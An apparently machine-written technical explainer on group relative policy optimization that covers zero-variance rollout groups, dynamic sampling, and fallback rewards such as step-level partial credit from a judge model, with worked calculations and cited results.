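# Switching reward sources by group outcome in group-relative policy optimization

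## How GRPO compares rollouts, and why equal rewards teach nothing

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and developers now use it widely on tasks where a program can check the answer. If the model fails a prompt every time, or solves it every time, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from comparing the answers. Many variants of GRPO therefore switch to another signal for those prompts, such as a judge's grade or a bonus for brevity.

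### From a reward to an update

In reinforcement learning, the policy is what chooses the actions. In Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy is the language model being trained. It generates completions to prompts, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer uses the grades to update the model's weights. A rollout is one complete sample from the policy, such as a solution to a problem or, for an agent, the full sequence of actions in a task. The G rollouts sampled for the same prompt form a group.

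The scores usually come from a verifier, an automatic check that marks a rollout 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes verifiers that compare a final answer with a known one, run generated code against unit tests, or check a formatting constraint. The rule in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, is about as plain as such a rule can be: 1 if the response contains the correct final answer, 0 otherwise. A near miss and complete nonsense both get 0. (*DeepSeekMath* scored its rollouts with a learned reward model instead. Graded scores of that kind seldom tie exactly, so ties are mostly a problem of 0/1 marks.)

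Training tries to raise the expected reward. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ produces rollout $y$ on prompt $x$. The expected reward is a sum over every possible rollout, which nobody can compute, but because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient is an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

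This is the policy gradient. In practice the trainer samples some rollouts and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

Raw rewards give a noisy estimate of the gradient, so the trainer first subtracts a baseline $b$ from each reward $R$. This doesn't change the expected gradient as long as $b$ does not depend on the rollout. The probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero, and so does its product with $b$. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage. The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

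The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. GRPO does away with that network and uses the group's mean reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator subtracts the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward, and the denominator divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The small constant $\epsilon$, which *AgentMath* (2025) says is for numerical stability, prevents division by zero. Every token of rollout $i$ gets the same $A_i$. The group mean depends on the rollout being scored because it includes that rollout's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless because centring on the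 group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times what centring on the other rollouts' mean would give, and the learning rate absorbs the factor.

The full objective also includes clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours by more than a set fraction of its value at sampling time. The KL penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to pull the policy back toward a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

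### One group of eight

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 \cdot 7}/8 \approx 0.33$. The correct rollout has an advantage of $0.875 / 0.33 \approx +2.65$, and each of the seven wrong ones has $-0.125 / 0.33 \approx -0.38$. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do in a GRPO group. In Mroueh's general formulas, when a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

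| Correct out of 8 | Correct rollout, with division | Wrong rollout, with division | Correct rollout, centred only | Wrong rollout, centred only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

These figures ignore $\epsilon$ and use the population standard deviation, as does *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026). Some papers, such as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which has $n-1$ in place of $n$. The lone success would then get +2.47 and the failures −0.35.

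The two right-hand columns show Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), the variant that Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed. It keeps the mean-centring but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They object that this division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves, where the standard deviation is small, and they call this a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length. In the original GRPO, that division makes the penalty per token for a wrong answer smaller as the answer gets longer.

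Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ narrows the gap between the updates from lopsided and evenly split groups, but the even split still has the largest update for a given difference in gradient direction. Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards the update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient direction of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. So, for the same difference in direction, a one-in-eight group moves the model about 66% as far as an evenly split group under GRPO, and about 44% as far under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates this difficulty bias when it describes the division as making the formula loudest on prompts that are almost decided. That description fits only the advantage of the lone odd rollout, which is 2.65 against 1.00 in an even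 split.

There is also little evidence that the choice changes accuracy on ordinary groups. When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways, the clear gain from Dr. GRPO was that wrong answers became substantially shorter. That comparison removed both divisions at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalization choices one at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school maths. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two random seeds, against 0.526 for the standard run, a gap no larger than the spread between seeds. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more once a fallback signal enters the formula, because it can greatly magnify very small differences in score.

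### Groups without variance

The top and bottom rows of the table show zero-variance groups, in which all rollouts receive the same reward. With a 0/1 verifier, these groups are either all-fail or all-success, and every other group is mixed. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be zero-variance on a large set of maths problems.

When all rewards in a group are equal, every numerator $r_i - \operatorname{mean}$ is zero, and so is every advantage. *PowerAtlas* (2026) proves that the clipped objective then has no reward-driven gradient, regardless of the policy. The size of the shared reward doesn't matter. *PowerAtlas* penalizes malformed outputs, but if all eight outputs in a group are malformed, they get the same penalty and provide no signal. Scoring failures −1 instead of 0 would not help when every output fails. Implementations often set the zero explicitly.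 *TRCA* (2026), for example, sets the advantage to 0 whenever the standard deviation is 0, so that rounding errors cannot create a false signal.

The advantages are all zero whether every rollout in a group succeeds or every one fails, but for slightly different reasons. Eight rewards of 1 would make all eight rollouts more likely if GRPO didn't subtract the group mean. Eight rewards of 0 would have no effect even without that subtraction.

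On a hard task, groups can keep scoring all zeros for a long time. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, analyse a toy task that takes $H$ correct moves in a row, each of which the policy picks with probability $q$. A fixed policy needs, on average, at least $q^{-H}/G$ groups to get its first success. With five moves, $q = 0.1$ and groups of eight, this bound is 12,500 groups. In real training, updates from other prompts may raise $q$ before then. Yang and colleagues also point out that failures in the same group can differ. One agent may go back and forth between two rooms while another explores the whole house and then picks up the wrong object, but the verifier gives both a zero.

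The model can still change when every advantage in a group is zero. The KL penalty is part of the loss, not the reward, so it still has a gradient on a zero-variance group unless the policy matches the reference model. So does an entropy bonus, which some trainers add to keep the model's outputs varied. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the size of each part of the gradient. The reward-driven part grew with reward variance, while the KL and entropy part stayed flat and made up almost the whole update in the lowest buckets. Wang and colleagues blame these updates for a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies from sample to sample but hardly depends on the prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that KL regularization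 dominated the update on zero-variance maths problems.

Many recent training runs have no KL term. Liu, Chen and colleagues omit it, arguing that a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy drifts. *AgentMath* omits it to encourage exploration. With no KL term and no entropy bonus, a zero-variance group contributes no gradient.

### Switching the reward

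A switched reward fills the gap with a different score. Let $v_i$ be the verifier's mark for rollout $y_i$. In its general form the reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } 0 < \sum_j v_j < G \quad \text{(mixed)} \\ f(y_i) & \text{if } \sum_j v_j = 0 \quad \text{(all fail)} \\ h(y_i) & \text{if } \sum_j v_j = G \quad \text{(all succeed)} \end{cases}$$

The test on the group's outcome is the switching rule, and $f$ and $h$ are the fallback signals. GRPO then computes advantages from the $r_i$ as before.

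Most methods specify only part of this. *EviBack* (2026), which trains search agents, uses the verifier's scores if any rollout in the group succeeds and a teacher model if none does, so it has an $f$ but no $h$. Yang and colleagues also switch only on all-fail groups. Their $f$ is the share of an agent's steps that reach an observation new to that rollout, and a safety check turns the fallback off when those shares barely differ. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* proposes a proxy reward for both all-fail and all-success groups, computed from features of the model's internal activations. The fallback doesn't have to be a score. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) applies GRPO to mixed groups and skips all-success groups. For all-fail groups, it restarts a failed rollout partway through, tries several continuations and trains the model toward the ones that succeed.

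*EP-GRPO* (2026) instead adds a second reward to every group. It sums an outcome advantage and a progress advantage, so only the progress advantage remains in a zero-variance group. A permanent bonus can conflict with the verifier's reward. Yang and colleagues note that a short, efficient success may visit fewer new places than a long, aimless failure, so an exploration bonus would partly cancel the credit for succeeding. With their switch, the advantages in a mixed group are exactly those of plain GRPO. This guarantee covers only a single update from given weights, because once the fallback has changed the weights, the model samples different rollouts and its later mixed groups differ from those of a plain GRPO run.

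The other alternative is to discard groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025) does this, so it needs no $f$ or $h$.

In plain GRPO with a verifier, a rollout's reward depends only on that rollout, and the rest of the group affects only the baseline. A switched reward also depends on the other rollouts, since a wrong answer earns $f(y)$ if the other seven are also wrong and 0 if any of them is right. GRPO's usual justification does not cover such rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that the GRPO update can then differ from the true gradient of the expected reward, and that in the extreme case where the whole group shares one reward, GRPO loses the signal entirely.

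Any switched reward raises the questions of how the switch affects the advantages and what behaviour it rewards. The fallback scores are centred in the same way as the verifier's rewards, so in an all-fail group with unequal scores, some wrong answers must get positive advantages. Their size relative to the advantages of real successes depends on the normalization. The question of what behaviour the switch rewards matters most on prompts where the success probability is close to 0 or 1 and the same model can be scored by $f$ or $h$ in one group and by the verifier in the next.

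## How often all rollouts agree, and what discarding those groups costs

A trainer needs a fallback signal only when a group has zero variance, and for a single prompt the chance of that is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the success probability, the chance that one rollout from the current model passes the verifier. If the $G$ rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

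$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The formula gives the same share of zero-variance groups at $p$ and $1-p$, but practically all of these groups are all-fail at $p = 0.01$ and all-success at $p = 0.99$. Larger groups reduce the share least at these extremes. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts cuts it from 43% to under 19% at $p = 0.1$, but only from 92% to 85% at $p = 0.01$.

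Ordinary sampling meets the independence condition because the model generates each rollout without reference to the others. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) instead draws correlated rollouts to cover more of the model's range of answers, which produced consistently fewer zero-variance groups throughout training.

### Why the average success rate misleads

Prompts in a training set vary widely in difficulty, so putting their average $p$ into the formula underestimates the share of zero-variance groups. Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.01$ and half have $p = 0.99$. The average is 0.5, for which the table gives a share of 0.8% with groups of eight, but the true share is 92%.

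The general reason is that $p^G + (1-p)^G$ is a convex function of $p$, high at both ends and low in the middle. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, apply this to GRPO and claim that the true rate always exceeds the simple prediction. (Strictly, the two are equal if every prompt has the same $p$, but no real dataset is like that.)

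They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with four rollouts per group. At the untrained model's accuracy of about 0.25, we would expect 32% of groups to have zero variance. In the log of one run, 69% of 800 groups did, with about 55% all-fail and 14.5% all-success. The comparison is slightly inexact because the accuracy was measured on test problems, while the groups come from training. But the average reward in that run was between 0.25 and 0.40, and a higher average would lower the expected share.

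A second figure from Nie and colleagues, that 90% of groups of two agree against a predicted 56%, seems less reliable. They report that 57.5% of prompts had $p = 0$ and 22.5% had $p = 1$. If the remaining 20% had $p = 0.5$, the formula gives exactly 90%. Estimating each $p$ from only two rollouts would produce this pattern, and in that case 80% of pairs actually agreed, which is still well above 56%.

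Bay and Yearick did the same calculation on a much larger scale. The Big-Math dataset records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 problems in 64 attempts. Putting each problem's solve rate into the formula gives the 44% share of silent groups (their name for zero-variance groups) at $G = 8$. The share is 59% at $G = 4$, 32% at $G = 16$ and still 17% at $G = 64$. They also drew groups of eight directly from the logged attempts and got 43%.

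In 64 attempts per problem, the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick assume that these 11.2% would never produce a mixed group at any group size, which is too strong. A model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.01$ has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so some of those problems would eventually produce a mixed group. The figures also describe one fixed model, whereas $p$ changes during training.

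### How large an update a mixed group gives

A group that escapes zero variance can still carry very little signal. As noted earlier, the update from a mixed group is the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average gradient directions of its correct and wrong rollouts. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. With $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, the standard deviation is

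$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Correct rollouts make up a share $k/G$ of the group, and each has an advantage of $(1 - k/G)/\sigma$. Together they push the model along their average direction with a weight equal to the product of those two numbers, $\sigma^2/\sigma = \sigma$. The wrong rollouts push it away from their own average direction with the same weight. This weight is 0.33 for one success in eight and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for an even split. With rewards of 0 or 1, the identity holds exactly for any model and group size at the first update after sampling, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty.

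On a hard prompt, then, most groups have a multiplier of zero and the rest mostly have a small one. As groups get very large, the average multiplier approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.5$, groups of eight already reach 93% of that limit. At $p = 0.05$ they reach 54%. To get to 95% of the limit takes:

- 11 rollouts at $p = 0.5$
- 36 rollouts at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$
- 69 rollouts at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$

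A rule of thumb for falling short by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ is $G \ge 1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$. It gives 53 instead of 69 in the last case because it doesn't fully account for zero-variance groups. Trainers usually fix one group size, often 8 or 16, for every prompt. That is about right for a problem the model solves half the time, but far too small for one it solves one time in twenty.

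### Rates in real training runs

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* turns the share of zero-variance groups into a metric to watch during training, the advantage collapse rate (ACR). For a batch of $N$ groups with reward standard deviations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$,

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\sigma_j < 10^{-6}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The trainer already computes every $\sigma_j$, so the metric costs nothing. (The same paper proposes a remedy, AVSPO, that adds artificial reward values to collapsed groups.)

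Other papers report comparable rates for quite different tasks. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, train models to call external software tools. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, train agents that operate a phone through its screen. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) trains a model to judge image quality.

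| Source | Setting | Share without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* | Maths, six Qwen2.5 models, G = 8 | 45% at 0.5B parameters, 28% at 14B |
| *EP-GRPO* | Maths (MATH dataset), G = 8 | 59% overall, rising from 54% to 62% |
| Nie and colleagues | Grade-school maths, Qwen3.5-9B, G = 4 | 69% |
| Liu, Qian and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B | About 80% |
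| Hu and colleagues | Phone agents | 14% of advantages within 0.01 of zero at the start, 48% later |
| *MR-IQA-2* | Image quality | 16% |

The choice of prompts explains part of the spread. The runs behind the 28–45% used 500 maths problems of intermediate difficulty, picked to produce varied rewards, so an unselected set would probably do worse. But the benefit of selecting prompts before training doesn't last. Liu, Qian and colleagues had already removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from their single-turn data, yet only about 20% of prompts gave a signal. The type of reward also matters. Graded rewards tie less often than 0/1 marks because they can give partial credit, for example to a prediction of image quality that is nearly right.

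Where papers track the rate of zero-variance groups over time, it tends to rise. In the *EP-GRPO* run it rose from 53.6% of training steps early on to 61.8% late, and the model generated more than 46 million tokens in such groups over the whole run. The rise may partly reflect success, because the count does not separate all-success groups from all-fail ones, though *EP-GRPO* treats it as a failure that gets worse with training. *DAPO* logged the all-correct share separately and found that it kept growing. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, where each of 6,000 prompts had a single trainable parameter, the zero-variance share climbed toward 100% because the prompts got solved.

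Prompts also tend to keep the same outcome from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next. In the tool-calling runs, when all of a prompt's rollouts were correct in one epoch, they were all correct again in the next more than 80% of the time for most of training, and more than 90% of the time in multi-turn tasks. *Where Groups Split* (2026) cites similar findings by others, in which many prompts stayed solved or unsolved for an entire run.

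### Uniform groups and final accuracy

Runs with more zero-variance groups end up with worse models, but it is hard to tell how much of this is causal. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and test performance. They compared a stronger and a weaker version of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they recorded this share and divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores.

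This can't show that all-fail groups hold a model back. The share of problems a model always fails measures how good it is on the training problems, so a better model will have fewer all-fail groups and a higher test score whether or not those groups do any harm. The two versions may also differ in ways that affect both numbers. Successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence than the reported significance ($p < 0.001$) implies.

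*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports the same result across a broader set of 245 configurations, which combine five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The collapse rate in the first 100 steps correlated at −0.785 with final accuracy on a maths benchmark, though larger models generally had both lower collapse rates and higher accuracy. The paper's temperature test is evidence against a simple causal reading. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes the rollouts more varied, reduced the collapse rate from 0.46 to 0.05, but accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 54%.

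Changing the group size comes closer to an experiment. When Nie and colleagues went from groups of four to groups of eight, the accuracy of the group-centred baseline after 200 steps rose from 28.4% to 81.7%, averaged over seven seeds. This is consistent with zero-variance groups having left the runs with groups of four short of training signal. But the runs with groups of eight also used different gradient accumulation and a shorter limit on answer length. A bigger problem is that the gain may not reflect mathematics learned. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% in a separate test on 200 questions of the same kind, with random sampling and room for 512 tokens. It could evidently solve most of these problems from the start, so much of the gain may come from learning to finish in time or to mark the answer in the expected format.

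Direct evidence also suggests that a shortage of signal is only part of the problem with hard prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often each prompt contributed to an update in runs with groups of eight. Prompts labelled unlearnable contributed 2.14 times per run on average, learnable ones 3.13 times and easy ones 5.26 times. Yet 35 of the 156 prompts in the exposure analysis contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so it isn't clear that more mixed groups would have helped them.

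### Dynamic sampling

The default remedy is to throw the uniform groups away and replace them. *DAPO* calls this dynamic sampling, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $G$ rollouts for each from the current model.
2. Mark every rollout with the verifier.
3. Drop each group with 0 or $G$ correct rollouts and put the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, return to the first step with more prompts, leaving the model unchanged.
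5. Once it is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

Every update then uses the same number of prompts with a non-zero gradient. Under plain GRPO, this number shrinks as the model solves more of the training set, which makes the gradient noisier.

If a share $u$ of groups is uniform and the trainer discards them, it must generate about $1/(1-u)$ times as many rollouts to fill a batch. That is 1.8 times as many at the Big-Math rate of 44%, 2.4 times at the rate in *EP-GRPO* and 5 times at 80%. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the filter can identify a useless group only after the trainer has generated all its rollouts.

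*DAPO* argues that dynamic sampling need not slow training. In a synchronous system every step waits for the longest answers, so generating extra rollouts in the meantime adds little time, and the model needs fewer steps to reach the same score. This depends on the hardware and the task. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that dynamic sampling significantly increased their training time. In *MR-IQA-2*, it required 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per epoch. The formula predicts only 1.19 times as many rollouts, since 16% of the groups had zero variance under plain GRPO. In practice it is evidently a lower bound, perhaps because the trainer draws new prompts in whole batches and doesn't need all of them.

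A second drawback is that the model still learns nothing from the hardest prompts when their groups are discarded. With groups of 16, a prompt with $p = 0.01$ passes the filter 15% of the time. If half the dataset had $p = 0.01$ and the other half $p = 0.5$, the hard half would make up only 13% of the buffer. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling therefore biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems.

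The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to plain GRPO. A uniform group left in the batch contributes no reward gradient, so the groups that do contribute have the same 13% to 87% mix. Dynamic sampling adds more groups with that mix to each update. For a fallback signal, the relevant comparison is between training without most hard prompts and training with them using a less trustworthy score.

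That is also the best argument for discarding these groups. In every group that remains, the advantages compare answers that passed the verifier with answers that failed it. The update doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, a length bonus or a majority vote, so the model has nothing new to exploit. Discarding an all-success group also loses little if correctness is the only goal, because the model already gets that prompt right.

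Discarding these groups does not protect against verifier mistakes, though. If the model can't solve a prompt at all and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain at least one false success. The filter keeps those groups, each of which trains the model to repeat a wrong answer, and discards all the correctly marked groups for that prompt.

### Keeping, masking and resampling compared

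An alternative to generating more rollouts is to keep the uniform groups in the batch or mask them (leave them out of the loss). Without a KL term or an entropy bonus, the choice changes only the number of groups the loss is averaged over. If 44% of groups are uniform, averaging over all groups makes the gradient 56% as large as averaging over only the mixed ones. Optimizers such as AdamW, which *DAPO* used, rescale their steps and undo much of that difference. With a KL term, masking also removes the pull toward the reference model on those prompts.

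Resampling changes more, and the evidence on whether it improves the final model is mixed. The strongest result for it comes from *DAPO*, which calls it dynamic sampling. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest single gain in the sequence. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the 8-point gain measures its effect on top of the other changes, not what it would add to plain GRPO.

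Smaller comparisons show much less gain from filtering with resampling. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways, averaging 71.2% on four benchmarks with plain GRPO and 70.6% with filtering and resampling. Nearly all of the gap comes from one benchmark, so the result is best read as a tie. In *MR-IQA-2*, resampling improved the average correlation with the reference quality scores by less than 0.01. The project went back to plain GRPO because the gain did not justify the training time.

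*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight raised the training objective but not accuracy. The higher objective is unsurprising, because the method replaces groups that contribute zero with groups that contribute something. The paper suggests that accuracy didn't improve because the filter may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. Dynamic sampling as *DAPO* defines it can't do this, because it drops whole groups and never single rollouts. A simpler possibility is that plain GRPO already learns from every mixed group it samples, so the extra mixed groups mainly reduce the number of training steps needed.

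The toy simulation by Bay and Yearick fits that view. Dynamic sampling was the fastest of three methods at raising the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts, but it used 3.5 times as many samples. Plain GRPO still reached a 99% success rate on those prompts by the end of the run. However, the simulation keeps sampling every prompt for 150 steps, and learning on one prompt doesn't affect the others. A language model may train on a hard prompt only a few times.

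### Spending fewer rollouts on uniform groups

If resampling mainly speeds up training, a trainer can get some of the same benefit by predicting which groups will be uniform and not generating them. Liu, Qian and colleagues skip a prompt if all its rollouts were correct in the last one or two epochs, because solved prompts usually stay solved. Combined with updating the model on only the most contrasting rollouts in each group, this reached comparable performance 1.7 times faster on single-turn tasks and 2.6 times faster on multi-turn ones. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* trains an estimator alongside the model to score prompts before any rollout and keeps those with intermediate predicted success. *Where Groups Split* also chooses prompts in advance, using a probe that predicts which groups will be mixed, and reports gains over plain GRPO on maths and logic with models of 1.7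 and 4 billion parameters.

These methods save compute on prompts that are too easy or too hard, but skipping a hard prompt doesn't teach the model to solve it. Other methods generate more rollouts for hard prompts instead. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of rollouts so that prompts with low pass rates also provide a learning signal. Zhang and colleagues start with eight rollouts per problem. If all eight fail, they add two at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the share of problems with at least one success by 26%. Their full method, which also trains on only some of the rollouts it generates, used about 48% less compute than GRPO and matched or slightly improved its accuracy.

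Extra rollouts help less on harder problems, however. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, which is 20 at $p = 0.05$ and 1,000 at $p = 0.001$. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, no number of attempts will produce a mixed group, and any reward signal has to come from differences between the failures.

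## When every rollout fails: scoring the failures with a second grader

When all eight answers to a maths problem are wrong, the verifier gives each one zero, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. But the answers are seldom equally wrong. One may be sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line, while another misreads the question at the start. A finer grader can provide the missing difference by scoring the first answer above the second.

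The second grader needs information that the verifier doesn't use, such as a worked solution or a list of intermediate results. It also has to rank the failures correctly. An all-fail group has no verified success to rank first, so the update depends entirely on the grader's scores.

### Finding the first mistake

*Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (SGPO; Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives failed answers partial credit. It shows a language model (the judge) the finished answer and a reference solution. The judge goes through the answer sentence by sentence and picks out the first clear mistake. The answer's score $s$ is the share of its steps that come before that mistake, so a five-step answer that first goes wrong in the fourth step scores 3/5. Because the judge has the reference solution, it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

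A process reward model, the better-known tool for grading reasoning step by step, could also serve as a fallback. It is a learned model that reads the beginning of an answer and predicts the chance that the finished answer will be correct, or how much the latest step has changed that chance. Chen and colleagues argue that the policy can learn to exploit these predictions because they are speculative, whereas their judge only has to find an error in what has already been written. That is plausible, but they compare SGPO only with GRPO and leave process reward models to future work.

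SGPO turns the score into a reward with an S-shaped curve:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - \gamma)}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The midpoint of the curve is at $\gamma$, and $\beta$ sets how steep it is. Chen and colleagues list the values in an order that gives $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$, but they probably mean the reverse, since $s$ never exceeds 1. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, an answer that goes wrong immediately gets 0.007, the 3/5 answer gets 0.73, and an answer that makes no mistake but runs out of space gets 0.993. With the values as listed, every wrong answer would get between 0.007 and 0.011.

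The formula covers any wrong answer, but the main training runs apply it only to all-fail groups, and only in the first three of twelve epochs. Chen and colleagues assume that any problem the model still fails after that is beyond its capacity. The rewards go through the usual GRPO advantage formula, including the division by the standard deviation. If seven of eight failures go wrong in the first step and one gets further, that one has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would have. If all eight go wrong at the same relative point, the advantages are zero again, though this rarely happened in practice.

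SGPO's gains over plain GRPO are consistent but small. Across five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on past AIME problems, SGPO raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The largest gain was for a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 63.7% with GRPO and 66.2% with SGPO. These figures come from the best-tuned runs. In repeated runs with a weaker judge, the same model averaged 64.6% with SGPO, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Plain GRPO still did better on OlympiadBench whichever judge SGPO used, and on AIME 2025 the model scored higher before training than after either method.

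SGPO looks better when we count the problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Across five benchmarks with 209 problems in total, it solved ten that GRPO missed and missed one that GRPO solved. We would expect this pattern from a method that adds signal only on problems the model keeps failing.

The method also adds little training time. The judge makes each step that uses it about 10% longer, but it runs in only a quarter of the epochs, so the whole run takes at most 2.5% longer.

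According to Chen and colleagues, SGPO helps most when failures are nearly right, because they contain one local error or hit the 8,192-token limit. The stronger models in their tests wrote about 6,000 tokens per answer, against about 1,000 for the weaker ones, so more of their failures were good reasoning cut short. If a model goes wrong in the first few lines every time, the judge has little to rank.

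### What partial credit reinforces

All tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so rewarding a failed answer for its good first half also makes its bad second half more likely.

The cost is visible in the toy problem for which Chen and colleagues prove that SGPO learns faster. The problem takes two steps. The policy gets the first one right with probability $a$ and, if it does, gets the second one right with probability $b$, so its success probability is $p = ab$. A rollout with both steps right gets a reward of 1. SGPO gives ½ for getting only the first step right, and GRPO gives 0. With groups of two, the expected update changes the log-odds of each correct step as follows:

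| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $a(1-a)\,b$ | $ab(1-b)$ |
| SGPO | $a(1-a)$ | $a^2 b(1-b)$ |

SGPO learns the first step faster than GRPO by a factor of $1/b$, which is large if the second step is hard, but it learns the second step more slowly, by a factor of $a$. The entire difference comes from groups in which one rollout fails at the first step and the other at the second. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, while SGPO scores the rollout that got further higher, which reinforces its wrong second step along with its correct first step.

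According to the theorem, if SGPO and GRPO both start from $a = b = ½$, both eventually succeed every time, and SGPO has the higher success probability after every update. The lead is modest at first, with one update raising $p$ from 0.250 to 0.290 under SGPO and to 0.282 under GRPO. The proof assumes a judge that never errs, and it leaves out sampling noise because it uses the average update.

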